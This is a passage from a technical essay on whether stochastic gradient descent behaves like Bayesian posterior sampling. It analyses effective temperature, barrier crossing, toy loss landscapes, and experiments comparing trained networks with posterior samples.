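The curvature cancels, so the same β applies to steep and flat minima. The result also holds for losses of any shape if the steps are small and the noise is equally strong everywhere and in every direction. In a steady state, the downhill drift at each point, η∇L times the density p, must balance the random spreading from dense regions to sparse ones, (η²σ²/2B)∇p. This gives ∇log p = −β∇L with the same β.

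Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, do this analysis for many parameters near a quadratic minimum. They find that SGD's distribution is closest to the posterior when the learning rate is η = 2B/(nσ²), where σ² is the gradient variance averaged over the parameters. Solving for n gives n = 2B/(ησ²), so the match is best when β equals n.

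With isotropic noise, the analysis in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Smith and Le, 2017) leads to the same β as before, even though its "noise scale", ηn/B, contains the dataset size n. Smith and Le use the total loss, nL, and a distribution proportional to exp(−nL/T), where the temperature T is σ²/2 times the noise scale, or ηnσ²/(2B). Dividing nL by T therefore cancels n.

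For a batch of four million tokens and a learning rate of 10⁻⁴,

β = 8 × 10¹⁰ / σ²

β equals 10¹³, the value for a posterior on ten trillion tokens, only if σ² is about 0.008. If σ² were 1, a loss gap of 10⁻⁹ would change the log odds by 80 nats instead of the posterior's 10,000. If σ² were 10⁻⁵, β would be 8 × 10¹⁵, and SGD would be 800 times colder than the posterior. So SGD may be warmer or colder than the posterior, and dataset size alone doesn't determine which.

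Developers could still make β depend on n through their choice of settings. Smith and Le trained a small network to classify images of digits and found that, for training sets of more than about 20,000 images, the batch size with the best test accuracy grew in proportion to the size of the training set. Increasing B in proportion to n makes β proportional to n too, but this relationship comes from tuning and does not establish that β equals n.

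### Learning-rate decay, momentum and AdamW

Lowering the learning rate during training raises β. A tenfold reduction multiplies β by ten, as would a tenfold increase in batch size. Momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, lowers β. In the version that both papers analyse, a momentum coefficient of 0.9 lowers it by a factor of ten.

The formula applies to plain SGD. AdamW, the usual default, divides each parameter's gradient by its typical recent size. Near a minimum this size is mostly noise, about σ/√B, which makes the parameter's effective learning rate about η√B/σ. Substituting this into the formula gives

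β ≈ 2√B/(ησ)

With the same batch size and learning rate, and σ² = 0.008, β is about 4.5 × 10⁸, which makes the temperature about 20,000 times higher than for plain SGD. This estimate is rough because it treats the rescaling as constant and ignores weight decay. It also implies that parameters with different σ have different temperatures. Mandt and colleagues show that when each parameter has its own learning rate, the best rates for approximating the posterior are inversely proportional to the noise variance. Methods like AdamW instead divide by the square root of that variance.

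### The noise floor

At a fixed learning rate, SGD keeps fluctuating above the bottom of its basin. In a quadratic basin with isotropic noise, each parameter raises the average loss by 1/(2β), so the total excess for d parameters is

d/(2β) = dησ²/(4B)

With a billion parameters and β = 10¹³, this floor is 5 × 10⁻⁵ nats per token, 50,000 times the 10⁻⁹ gap in the original example.

SGD's excess loss does not by itself prevent it from favoring the better of two basins whose minima differ by 10⁻⁹. A draw from the exact posterior has the same excess loss at this β, yet the posterior odds favor the better basin by 10,000 nats. If the basins have the same shape, the excess is equal in both and cancels. Over a very long run, SGD would spend more time in the better basin, provided that it can move between the two.

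The fluctuations are also why SGD can resemble a sampler. Mandt and colleagues describe three phases of training. SGD first searches for a basin, then descends fairly directly towards its minimum, and finally fluctuates around the minimum once the noise outweighs the gradient. Only the last phase resembles sampling, and their assumptions often fail in the first, which determines the basin SGD ends up in. Agreement with the posterior inside one basin is therefore a much weaker claim than premise 4, which concerns the choice between basins.

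### Noise that follows the curvature

The assumption of isotropic noise is a poor one for networks. If a model's probabilities are correct, a standard identity in statistics makes the variance of the per-token gradient in any direction equal to the curvature h in that direction. A well-trained language model may come close to this. Replacing σ² by h gives

β = 2B/(ηh)

SGD is then colder in flat directions than in steep ones, and no single temperature describes it.

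Each step multiplies the effect of earlier steps by 1 − ηh, so the effect of a batch lasts for about 1/(ηh) steps. The formula's β is twice the number of tokens processed in that time. In a steep direction, SGD's distribution is about as sharp as a posterior computed from recent tokens alone, because later steps have erased the effect of older tokens.

*Exact information accounting for SGD methods* (Balsubramani, 2026) proves that a single SGD step corresponds exactly to a Bayesian update. If the prior is a bell-shaped distribution centred on the current weights, and the loss on the next batch is treated as linear, Bayes' rule moves the centre to exactly where an SGD step would take the weights. The width stays the same, whereas repeated observations normally narrow a posterior. To recover SGD from a proper Gaussian likelihood, Balsubramani has to restore the uncertainty that each observation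 removes. SGD can therefore be Bayesian at every step without the distribution over weights sharpening in proportion to n.

Noise can also vary with position. Balsubramani notes an earlier result that the steady state of SGD minimises a free energy in which the training loss plays its usual role only if the noise is isotropic. Otherwise, another function of the weights takes the place of the loss. In one dimension, with noise variance C(w), the steady-state density is proportional to

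(1/C(w)) × exp(−(2B/η) ∫ L′(w)/C(w) dw)

Stronger gradient noise makes a basin easier to leave because SGD is more likely to climb a given rise in loss. Suppose two basins share a barrier and the noise variance is 1% higher throughout the better one. Ignoring the prefactors in the escape rates, SGD then favours the worse basin unless the loss gap is more than about 1% of the barrier's height. For gaps of 10⁻⁹ nats per token, small differences in gradient noise could easily make SGD favour the worse basin.

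### A model whose steady state is not the posterior

*Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Ziyin, Li and Ueda, 2025) gives a case where the two distributions are infinitely far apart. The paper's simplest network predicts y as uwx, so its output depends on its two weights, u and w, only through their product. Doubling one weight and halving the other therefore leaves the output unchanged, which is the rescaling symmetry described earlier. The query and key matrices in a transformer's attention layers have this symmetry too.

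A posterior spreads over the whole curve of settings with the same product, and its density varies along the curve only if the prior does. Full-batch gradient descent with very small steps keeps u² − w² constant, and adding isotropic noise makes this difference wander without limit. But minibatch noise acts only through the product, and Ziyin and colleagues prove that it makes u² − w² shrink exponentially towards zero. SGD therefore ends up on the lines where |u| = |w|. These lines have zero area, so their posterior probability is zero, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions is infinite in both directions.

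All the settings on the curve compute the same function, so this alone does not imply that SGD's distribution over functions differs from the posterior's. However, the distribution of the product uw also differs. If η/B exceeds a critical value, the product collapses to zero and the network learns nothing. If x is standard normal and y equals x plus standard normal noise, the critical value is 1/3 and the correct product is 1, so the collapse is a serious departure from the posterior.

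How much this matters depends on the batch size. With four million tokens per batch and a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, η/B is 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹, far below 1/3. If the variance of the gradient with respect to uw is about 1, u² − w² would shrink by less than one part in a hundred million over the 2.5 million steps needed to process ten trillion tokens. Weight decay also balances the weights, and would usually do so much faster. Ziyin and colleagues acknowledge that their results concern a minimal model. Their example refutes the general claim that SGD's steady state is the posterior, but the mechanism may be too slow to shape a large pretraining run.

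### Tempered posteriors within a region

A more modest claim is that SGD samples from a tempered posterior within the region it can reach. *Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2025) models late training as diffusion through a porous material. It uses both the learning coefficient λ and a spectral dimension, which describes how quickly SGD spreads through the low-loss parameter settings around a solution.

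If the diffusion coefficient D is roughly constant in a region, the local steady-state distribution is proportional to exp(−γL/D), where γ sets the strength of the pull towards lower loss. Apart from the prior, this is a tempered posterior with inverse temperature β = γ/D. D depends on λ and the spectral dimension, so the temperature can differ between regions, and SGD favours some solutions partly because they are easier to reach.

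Hennick and De Baerdemacker report that this tempering brings SGD's distribution over groups of solutions close to an approximate posterior on a toy dataset, but they chose the scale parameter in D by looking at how well the distributions matched. Their theory also assumes large batches and an approximate steady state, and it does not fully cover adaptive optimisers such as Adam. Their work therefore supports the general form exp(−βL) within a region more than any particular value of β.

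Their measurements of how far the weights travel bear on what training can reach. In ordinary diffusion, distance grows as the square root of the number of steps. In three small language models that they kept training after convergence, the exponent for distance against steps was 0.32, 0.33 and 0.49. At an exponent of one third, going twice as far takes eight times as many steps.

Sadrtdinov, Klimov and colleagues (2025), in *SGD as Free Energy Minimization*, propose that SGD with a fixed learning rate minimises

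F = U − TS

where U is the average training loss, S is the entropy of the distribution of weights, and T is a temperature that rises with the learning rate. The distribution that minimises F is proportional to exp(−L/T), so T corresponds to 1/β. Up to a factor of β and the choice of prior, the minimum value of F is the free energy of earlier sections.

They trained image classifiers at many fixed learning rates for 1.6 million steps each and measured U and S once training had settled. With a network too small to fit all its training data, they found that for each learning rate there was a temperature at which that run had the lowest F of all the runs. This temperature rose smoothly with the learning rate, as the hypothesis predicts.

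The test compares SGD's distributions only with those from other learning rates, not with every possible distribution, so SGD could pass without sampling from exp(−L/T). The entropy estimate also comes from 1,000 points along a single trajectory, so it measures the spread around one solution, not the odds between distant ones.

For a larger network that could fit every training example, the temperature fell to zero at low learning rates. At a solution that fits every example, each example's gradient vanishes, so the noise disappears and SGD can converge. A language model in pretraining is closer to the smaller network. Text is unpredictable and the model cannot memorise all of it, so the gradients of individual tokens remain noisy at the minimum and the noise floor persists.

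### Runs that end before a steady state

These results describe where SGD settles if it runs long enough. In a direction with curvature h, each step at learning rate η multiplies the distance from the minimum by about exp(−ηh). With a constant learning rate of 10⁻⁴, the 2.5 million steps in our example multiply it by about exp(−250h). SGD therefore has time to settle only in directions with curvature above about 0.004.

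If the noise also follows the curvature, the length of the run limits how cold SGD can become. A direction settles within T steps only if ηhT is about 1 or more, so β = 2B/(ηh) is at most about 2BT, or twice the number of tokens processed. Under these assumptions, a single pass of plain SGD can be much warmer than the posterior, but not much colder, in the directions that have settled. Reaching the larger values of β in the isotropic formula would take longer than the run.

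The earlier example of a flaw on one token in a billion shows how much training time matters. The loss has a curvature of about 10⁻⁹ along the weight that repairs the flaw. A posterior on ten trillion tokens would determine this weight to within about 0.01, while plain SGD would close only a fraction of 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ of the distance between the flawed value and the correct one. The data contain all the evidence and no barrier blocks SGD, but the average gradient is too small to move the weight far.

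AdamW largely removes this handicap because it divides the gradient by its typical size. If only the rare tokens affect the weight, the effective learning rate becomes η√B/√h, and the run is long enough for the distance to shrink by a factor of e about 16 times. This figure is approximate, because such tokens appear in only about one batch in 250 and AdamW's running averages would fluctuate a lot. It still suggests that AdamW could repair a rare flaw that plain SGD would leave almost untouched, if the flaw depends on weights with little other use and the repair is a simple downhill move.

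Mandt and colleagues also derive that, under their assumptions, no sampler that uses stochastic gradients can produce more than one effectively independent posterior sample per pass through the data. A pretraining run with one pass would therefore yield at most one sample. If the odds were overwhelming, one sample would be enough to select the better solution, provided the run had time to move between the solutions.

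### Crossing barriers

Suppose that two basins are separated by a barrier of height H, measured from the bottom of the worse one. To leave, SGD has to climb against the gradient through a run of favourable noise. Mandt and colleagues note that the time to escape typically grows exponentially with the height of the barrier. With constant isotropic noise,

time to cross ≈ exp(βH)

apart from factors that vary more slowly. If H is 10⁻⁹ nats per token and β is 10¹¹, the crossing takes on the order of e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³, steps. A loss gap of the same size would give odds of e¹⁰⁰ to 1 at this temperature. So the β that makes the preference overwhelming also makes the barrier impassable.

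The argument about trillions of tokens considers only the first effect. Combining the two gives a limit on how strong a preference SGD can acquire by moving between basins. A run of T steps can cross the barrier only if βH is at most about log T. The log odds between basins of the same shape are βΔL, so

odds in favour of the better basin ≲ T^(ΔL/H)

For T = 2.5 million steps, log T is 14.7. Odds of 100 to 1 require βΔL to be at least 4.6, so the barrier can be at most about three times the loss gap. If it is ten times the gap, the odds are at most about 4 to 1, and doubling the number of steps multiplies that limit by only 1.07. Under these assumptions, more data raises the limit on the odds as a power of T rather than through the factor exp(−nΔL).

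Learning-rate decay does not avoid this trade-off. While β is low, SGD moves freely between basins but only slightly favors one over another. Once βH passes about 15, it stops crossing, and further cooling lowers the loss within its current basin without changing which basin it is in. The relevant β for comparing the basins is therefore the one at which crossings stopped, which may be far below the final β.

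The limit is an idealisation. A network has many directions, and escape would be faster if they offered many possible routes or if the noise grew with the loss. There may also be a path between two solutions along which the loss never rises. But if a barrier separates them and the run never crosses it, the outcome depends on which basin the initial descent entered. Training then favours the better solution only if that descent tends to lead to it.

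### Moving along a valley

Networks have many connected parameter settings with nearly equal loss, and SGD can move between them without passing through higher loss. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (Larsson, 2026) studies this motion for Langevin dynamics, the continuous version of gradient descent with isotropic noise. For large β and a starting point of minimum loss, it derives how the process should move through the set of minima.

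The earlier example K = a²b² shows the mechanism. Its minima form a cross, and the valley along each arm widens towards the centre, so random motion drifts inwards, eventually reaches the crossing point and stays there. The posterior also concentrates there, because the crossing point has multiplicity 2, compared with 1 along the arms.

More generally, Larsson's analysis suggests that the process moves to solutions with lower and lower λ, or with higher multiplicity at the same λ, and ends at the most singular solution it can reach without leaving the set of minima. Singular learning theory predicts a preference in the same direction, but here the preference applies only among connected solutions. Larsson does not prove that the process converges to this limiting motion, and his method does not cover noise that follows the curvature.

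The drift does not require SGD to cross a barrier, but it still slows as β grows. For plain SGD, one step corresponds to η/β units of time in Larsson's equation. Over 2.5 million steps at β = 10¹³ and η = 10⁻⁴, random motion would carry each weight about seven millionths of a unit along the valley. The drift could be much stronger if moving one weight widened the valley in many directions, because the effects of those directions would add up. But a² b² has only one such direction, and at these settings the process would barely move from its starting point.

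### Experiments on toy landscapes

Simulations with one or two weights allow a direct comparison between SGD and the posterior. Suppose a model predicts y as Q(w)x, where Q is a polynomial in the weights, x has variance 1, and y is random noise unrelated to x. The excess loss is then Q²/2. At a minimum, where Q = 0, the gradient on an example is −xy∇Q. If ∇Q is also zero there, every example's gradient is zero, so SGD has no gradient noise at that point.

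The table gives four such landscapes, omitting the factor of 1/2.

| Excess loss | λ at the minima | Posterior as n grows | SGD in simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| (w + w₀)²(w − w₀)⁴ | 1/2 at −w₀, 1/4 at w₀ | Concentrates at w₀ | Moves to w₀ if the learning rate is high enough |
| (w + w₀)⁴(w − w₀)⁶ | 1/4 at −w₀, 1/6 at w₀ | Concentrates at w₀ | Stays in the basin where it starts |
| (a² + b²)²a² | 1/2 on the line a = 0, 1/3 at the origin | Concentrates at the origin | Drifts slowly towards the origin |
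| (a² + b²)²a⁴ | 1/4 on the line and at the origin, where m = 2 | Concentrates at the origin | Stops on the line |

In the first landscape, SGD seems to behave like the posterior, but for a different reason. With w₀ = 1.8, batches of 20 and a learning rate of 0.01, almost every run that starts near −w₀ leaves within 500 steps. The constant-noise formula predicts a waiting time of around e⁵⁷⁰. It fails because the noise grows with the loss and the steps are too large for the small-step approximation. At −w₀, ηh is about 1.7, close to 2, above which each step ends farther from the minimum than it began. Moving the minima further apart makes escape easier even though it raises the barrier, because it also makes the minimum at −w₀ sharper.

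In the second landscape, both minima are flat enough for the noise to vanish, and runs that start near −w₀ stay there. More runs end at w₀, but only because its basin is wider and more runs start inside it. The posterior also favours w₀ only weakly. The values of λ differ by 1/12, so the odds in favour of w₀ grow as n^(1/12), which is only about 12 at n = 10¹³, apart from a constant factor. SGD therefore doesn't follow the posterior's shift towards w₀ as n grows, but its odds of ending there are not far from the posterior's.

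The two-dimensional cases show the effect of the noise. In the third landscape, the loss is quadratic in a near the line a = 0, so individual batches push SGD slightly off the line. Beside the line, the loss slopes down partly towards the origin, so SGD zigzags towards the origin, more and more slowly. In the fourth landscape, the loss grows as a⁴ near the line, so there is no noise to start this motion. SGD stops wherever it reaches the line, even though no barrier separates it from the origin.

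The same problem can arise in a network when a useful change needs two parts that have no effect separately. If u and w are both zero and the output depends on them only through uw, the gradient with respect to each is zero on every example. Ziyin and colleagues point out that weights that start at zero in their model stay there with certainty. A Bayesian learner would still compare all values of uw and could strongly favour a nonzero one. SGD would leave both weights at zero, however many tokens supported the change, unless other weights or added noise moved one of them.

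Results for models with one or two weights cannot establish how often this happens in a network with billions. Levine calls it a central open question whether the geometry of singular learning theory predicts which solutions gradient descent selects, and lists it as a problem for mathematicians under the name "Opposing staircases".

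## Experiments comparing trained networks with posterior samples

Those simulations used at most two weights. For larger networks, some researchers have compared how often SGD and the posterior each produce a given function. Others have sampled weights from the posterior and checked whether their predictions match those of trained networks.

### How often training finds each function

Mingard and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, using 10,000 images from the MNIST collection. Each run began from new random weights and stopped after the first epoch in which the network classified every training image correctly. They recorded the network's answers on 100 other images and treated those answers as the function it had learned. They estimated the probability that SGD finds a given function as the share of a million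 runs that ended in it. They also drew a million functions from an approximation to the posterior.

Out of 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible strings of answers, the same few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability under both methods. If all strings were equally likely, almost certainly none would have come up twice. The two methods' estimates of a function's probability usually agreed to within a factor of ten. Functions found by both methods covered 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the posterior samples. On average, the SGD-trained networks misclassified 1.88% of the test images and the posterior samples misclassified 1.61%.

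The correlation also held for convolutional networks on pictures of clothing, a recurrent network on 45,000 film reviews, and a small network on 301 measurements of the ionosphere, though it was weaker in some of these cases. On the digit images, it became stronger as the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000.

These runs stopped too early for SGD to reach a steady state, so the theory of its stationary distribution cannot explain the agreement. Mingard and colleagues suggest that when a function occupies an enormous volume of parameter space, training also tends to reach it from many starting points. They compare this with RNA evolution, in which populations tend to reach the shapes that random sequences fold into most often. If they are right, the initial descent already favours the functions that are most probable under the prior.

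The agreement weakened when Mingard and colleagues randomised 20% of the training labels. Trained networks then misclassified 13.4% of the test images, compared with 5.8% for posterior samples. The functions found by both methods accounted for 99.3% of the posterior but only 24.3% of the trained networks. They attribute this to the posterior being spread more evenly across functions, so that other influences on training can have more effect. The parallel with language models is loose, because text is also unpredictable but pretraining does not require a model to fit every token.

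Under the all-or-nothing likelihood described earlier, functions that fit every training label differ in posterior probability only because of the prior, so the experiment cannot determine β. (The runs with squared-error loss used a Gaussian likelihood instead, but they also distinguished functions only by their predictions on the test images.) The result is evidence that, among functions that fit every training label, SGD is more likely to find those with higher prior probability. *Deep lifts* (2026) cites it to support treating trained weights as a sample from a distribution proportional to exp(−βL), but the result does not link β to the size of the dataset.

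### Optimisers and batch sizes

The posterior does not depend on the training settings, so any effect they have is a departure from it. Mingard and colleagues tried four variants of SGD, and the distribution over functions from each correlated well with the posterior. Adam and Adagrad gave very similar distributions, as did RMSprop and Adadelta, but the two pairs differed noticeably from each other.

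Batch size had a larger effect. With Adam and cross-entropy loss, the average test error was 1.13% for batches of 32, 2.20% for batches of 128 and 2.67% for batches of 512. Quadrupling the learning rate for batches of 512 reduced the error to 2.14%, and the most common functions then had nearly the same probabilities as with batches of 128. This is roughly what we would expect if the ratio of batch size to learning rate sets the temperature. With squared-error loss, however, larger batches gave lower error.

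Mingard and colleagues call these second-order effects, which is reasonable when posterior probabilities vary over hundreds of orders of magnitude. But the effects matter when loss gaps are tiny. If changing the batch size can double the error rate, it could easily also change which of two almost equally good solutions training finds.

### What the Gaussian-process approximation leaves out

Computing the exact posterior for a network with 1,024 units per layer is impractical, so Mingard and colleagues used the limit of infinite width. In a very wide network with random weights, each output is a sum of many independent contributions, so the outputs for any set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution. This distribution over functions is called a Gaussian process, and its covariances depend on the architecture and the distribution of the initial weights. Conditioning on the training labels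 takes only linear algebra with squared-error loss, but cross-entropy loss requires a further approximation, which may be why the agreement was looser with that loss.

In this limit, the data do not change the covariances, so the posterior cannot adapt the network's hidden features to the task. The limit resembles the earlier case of a network with a frozen first layer, where the posterior does not jump from one singularity to another as n grows. The comparison therefore does not test singular learning theory's prediction that the posterior switches from a simple solution to a more accurate one.

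Infinite width does not by itself make gradient descent Bayesian. The neural tangent kernel gives an exact theory of gradient descent with infinitesimal steps in infinitely wide networks. Mingard and colleagues drew ten million samples from it, but the functions they found accounted for only 65.8% of the SGD runs and 77.5% of the Gaussian-process samples. Many fairly probable functions that appeared in both the SGD runs and the Gaussian-process samples were missing.

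### Random weights that fit the data

Drawing random weights until a network fits the training set avoids the approximation. This "guess and check" procedure samples exactly from the posterior over perfect fits, but the number of guesses needed grows so fast that it works only for tiny datasets. Researchers have used it to test the volume hypothesis, which is that SGD finds solutions that generalise well mainly because they occupy far more of parameter space than those that do not.

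In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) tried to reconcile two conflicting results. Peleg and Hein (2024) used at most 32 training examples and found that guess and check generalised worse than SGD. Yang and colleagues (2026) used larger datasets and a method from molecular dynamics, and found that typical low-loss networks often matched or beat networks trained with carefully tuned SGD.

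Pakman and colleagues studied networks with between 76,000 and 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1, trained on 30, 300 or 600 images. They counted the weight settings that produce each combination of training and test accuracy, using a random walk that becomes less likely to revisit a combination the more often it has visited it. The size of the correction needed to make the walk visit all combinations equally often gives the count for each. The advantage of gradient training over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew. This fits the tighter agreement that Mingard and colleagues saw with more data, although 600 images is a very small dataset.

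Other results give less support to the idea that training samples from the posterior. In *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022), networks trained with Adam had much lower test accuracy than the average over all weight settings with the same training loss. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues prove in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) that guess and check generalises worse as networks get wider but better as they get deeper. Agreement between trained networks and posterior samples in one architecture may therefore not carry over to another.

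*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) points out that the volume hypothesis also does not predict how the volume of minima changes with the dataset size n.

### Cold posteriors

Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, sampled the weights of two finite networks using gradient steps with added noise. One was ResNet-20, an image classifier fitted to the 50,000 small photographs in the CIFAR-10 training set. The other classified film reviews as positive or negative. The researchers averaged the sampled networks' predictions and compared them with those of a single network trained with SGD.

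They also varied a temperature T that divides the logarithm of the whole posterior, including the prior, so that β = n/T. A temperature of 0.01 amounts to counting every training example 100 times. At T = 1, which gives the true posterior, the averaged predictions were worse than SGD's, but lowering T improved them substantially. For the image classifier, accuracy rose once T fell below about 0.1, and even at T = 0.0001 the averaged predictions beat both the true posterior's and SGD's. For the film reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2.

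Wenzel and colleagues first checked whether faulty sampling could explain the advantage of cold posteriors (T < 1). On small networks, with data generated from the prior itself, their sampler agreed with a more exact method and T = 1 gave the best predictions, as theory requires. On CIFAR-10, cold posteriors did better than T = 1 at every batch size from 32 to 256. They suspected that the prior was the cause, because a random draw from it typically put nearly all images into the same few classes. But changing the prior's variance did not remove the effect, and the effect was stronger in larger networks.

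The finding shows that SGD and the true posterior can yield measurably different predictors, at least under that prior. Wenzel and colleagues measured how well the posterior predicts at each temperature but did not measure the temperature of SGD, so their results do not show that SGD samples from a cold posterior.

### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) tried to sample the posterior as accurately as possible, however much computation that took. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which treats the weights as the position of a particle on a surface given by the posterior density. It gives the particle a random push, follows its motion for many small steps, then accepts or rejects the end point to correct for numerical error. Every step uses the gradient over the whole dataset, which avoids minibatch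 noise, and with enough time the samples follow the true posterior.

Izmailov and colleagues drew posterior samples using 40,960 CIFAR-10 images. They ran three chains on 512 specialised processors and kept 240 samples from each chain. Each sample took 70,248 steps, and the total computation equalled more than 60 million epochs of SGD.

The averaged HMC predictions were more accurate than those of a single SGD network or an ensemble of 50 networks trained separately with SGD. The ensemble's predictions differed from HMC's, but were about as close to them as those of a standard method for sampling from the posterior, which adds noise to SGD.

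The ranking changed when the test images contained noise, blur or other corruptions. HMC was then the least robust of the methods tested, and under severe corruption even a single SGD network beat it. One possible reason is that some weights have no effect on the network's output for the training images. Under the posterior, these weights stay as random as they were under the prior, whereas SGD with weight decay shrinks them towards zero. This difference may affect predictions only on unfamiliar inputs, such as corrupted images.

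Izmailov and colleagues checked whether the chains had converged by comparing the variation across all chains with the variation within each one. The ratio is close to 1 if the chains sample the same distribution. It was below 1.1 for 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98% on film reviews, but very large for some of the weights.

About four years later, Bushnaq argued in *This paper claims to sample the Bayesian posterior of NN training* that the chains had not sampled the posterior properly. The posterior is a distribution over weights, so a correct sampler should spend more time in larger basins. Chains whose predictions agree might still visit many different functions without giving each basin its proper share of time. Bushnaq suspects that the chains jumped between basins and gave too much weight to small ones, which tend to generalise worse.

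He describes HMC as generalising worse than SGD, the result that prompted his suspicion, but the paper reports this only for corrupted images. On ordinary test images HMC did better, as his own view implies. He also holds that no method can improve on Bayesian updating, but this is guaranteed only on average and only if the prior and model match the source of the data. Wenzel and colleagues could ensure that match only by generating the data themselves.

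His point about the weights does not depend on that misreading, but poor mixing in the weights may be harmless. Swapping two hidden units changes the weights without changing the function, so chains in different copies of a solution would disagree about the weights even if each sampled functions correctly. Izmailov and colleagues also think that a jump between isolated basins is extremely unlikely, and that each chain moved through connected regions containing many different functions. A more serious possibility is that all three chains missed the same large basins, and agreement between their predictions would not rule this out.

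### Why colder posteriors predicted better

Izmailov and colleagues found no cold-posterior effect on the film reviews. With HMC and a narrower prior, T = 1 gave the highest accuracy of the temperatures they tried. They then reran Wenzel and colleagues' code on images and traced the effect to data augmentation, the practice of showing a network randomly flipped and cropped copies of each image. The effect disappeared without augmentation. The copies provide some extra information, but the likelihood still counts each image once, so a lower temperature may partly correct an undercount. Wenzel and colleagues had considered this explanation, but the effect survived without augmentation in their own test, which was slightly inconclusive.

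*A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks* (Aitchison, 2020) gives a related explanation based on curated labels. If a dataset includes an image only when five people independently gave it the same label, and a model assigns that label probability p, the probability of five matching labels is p⁵. Counting the label once would then understate the evidence by a factor of five, which T = 0.2 would roughly correct. *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (2024) cites later work on curation, augmentation, priors and underfitting, so augmentation may not be the only cause.

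Augmentation and curation both make n understate the evidence, whereas duplicated documents make n overstate it. Neither gives a reason to expect a cold posterior for ordinary text. If a cold posterior were appropriate, it would make tiny gaps more decisive. At T = 0.1, a lead of 10,000 nats becomes 100,000.

### The probability of drawing a trained network at random

In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) measured volumes in weight space around individual networks. Starting from a trained network, they moved in random directions until its predictions had changed by an average KL divergence of 0.01 nats. From these distances, they estimated the probability that random initial weights would land in that neighbourhood. Random directions usually miss those in which the neighbourhood extends furthest, so they used information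 from the optimiser to favour directions in which the predictions change slowly.

For Pythia 31M, a small language model, the estimate is one in 10^(3.6 × 10⁸). This corresponds to about 830 million nats, or 39 bits for each of the model's 31 million parameters. Since computers usually store a parameter in 32 bits or fewer, either the estimate is too low or the trained weights lie far outside the range that random initialisation usually produces. Scherlis and Belrose say they do not know how close their estimates are to the truth.

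Even so, the figure gives a sense of how much volumes could matter. If two such networks differed by 1% in the logarithm of this probability, the prior would favour one of them by 8.3 million nats. Over ten trillion tokens, the other would need a loss lower by 8.3 × 10⁻⁷ nats per token to compensate, about 800 times the gap in the original example. The neighbourhoods are also very coarse compared with that gap, since two networks within 0.01 nats of the same centre could differ in loss by far more than 10⁻⁹.

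The volume shrank with the tolerance at the rate expected if every parameter mattered, or λ = d/2. Estimates of the local learning coefficient are normally lower than this. Scherlis and Belrose think their rate is higher because they require the same predictions rather than just the same loss, or because their prior cuts off flat directions. They also used a limited number of directions, which may contribute, since almost any random direction includes some movement that changes the predictions.

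They also compared two image classifiers with 3.4 million parameters, one of which they had trained to do badly on a set of held-out images while still fitting the training data. This "poisoned" network's neighbourhood was larger than the other's for much of training but smaller at the end. The volume hypothesis predicts this final difference. But Scherlis and Belrose did not measure how often SGD finds each kind of network, and they think training probably doesn't sample from the exact posterior. They find it more plausible that SGD chooses between basins roughly in proportion to their prior probability.

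### Networks with attention

Recent comparisons have begun to include attention layers, the component that distinguishes transformers, but on small artificial tasks. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compares networks trained with AdamW on modular arithmetic with "high-entropy" networks, sampled to be typical of the weight settings that solve the task. Both generalised perfectly. After further training to memorise noisy examples, the high-entropy networks still scored about 95% on the original task, while the AdamW networks fell to about 75%. So AdamW did not find typical solutions, a difference that ordinary test accuracy did not reveal.

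*Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) studies the posterior of a model with attention and gives a reason why training without noise may not match it. Running noisy training to its steady state and then lowering the noise to zero leads to the sharpest version of the posterior. Removing the noise first can leave the network stuck in a different solution, even with unlimited training time.

Some research on "Bayesian" transformers addresses a separate question. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) shows that small transformers trained with AdamW can closely match the ideal Bayesian predictions about a sequence as they read it. A network can learn to make such predictions whether or not its weights resemble a posterior sample.

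### From thousands of examples to trillions of tokens

All the comparisons with trained networks described here are too small to test a gap of 10⁻⁹. The 10,000 even-or-odd labels in the main experiment of Mingard and colleagues contain at most 10,000 bits, or 6,931 nats. That is less than the 10,000-nat lead in the original example, so these labels could not give any hypothesis such a lead over random guessing.

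A gap of 10⁻⁹ nats per example over 10,000 examples adds up to 10⁻⁵ nats and changes the odds by 0.001%. Detecting this change by counting how often SGD finds each of two equally likely functions would take about 40 billion runs just to reduce the sampling error to the size of the effect. Mingard and colleagues did a million runs. Large odds are also hard to measure this way, because a million runs cannot measure odds much beyond a million to one, or 14 nats.

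The networks also made many passes over their data. Wenzel and colleagues trained their SGD baseline on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, whereas a language model is trained on most of its tokens only once or a few times. Close agreement after many passes is weak evidence about what a single pass would achieve, especially for skills that matter only on rare text.

Small experiments could still test the exponential rule, because the odds depend on the product nΔL. A gap of 10⁻³ over 10,000 examples gives the same 10 nats as a gap of 10⁻¹² over ten trillion tokens. Researchers would need two solutions with a known difference in training loss, and would count how often training ends in each as they vary n. If SGD behaved like the posterior, each additional example would change the log odds by ΔL, apart from the complexity term. The result still might not carry over to pretraining, because barrier heights,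 gradient noise and the number of steps need not scale in the same way.

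## Experiments tracking which of two solutions training prefers

Several groups have trained small networks on tasks with known competing solutions and checked throughout training which solution each network resembled. These experiments can show how the favored solution changes as data accumulate, which comparing finished networks with posterior samples does not reveal. If training follows the crossover formula, a simpler solution should dominate at first and a more accurate one replace it later.

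### Two ways to predict a sequence

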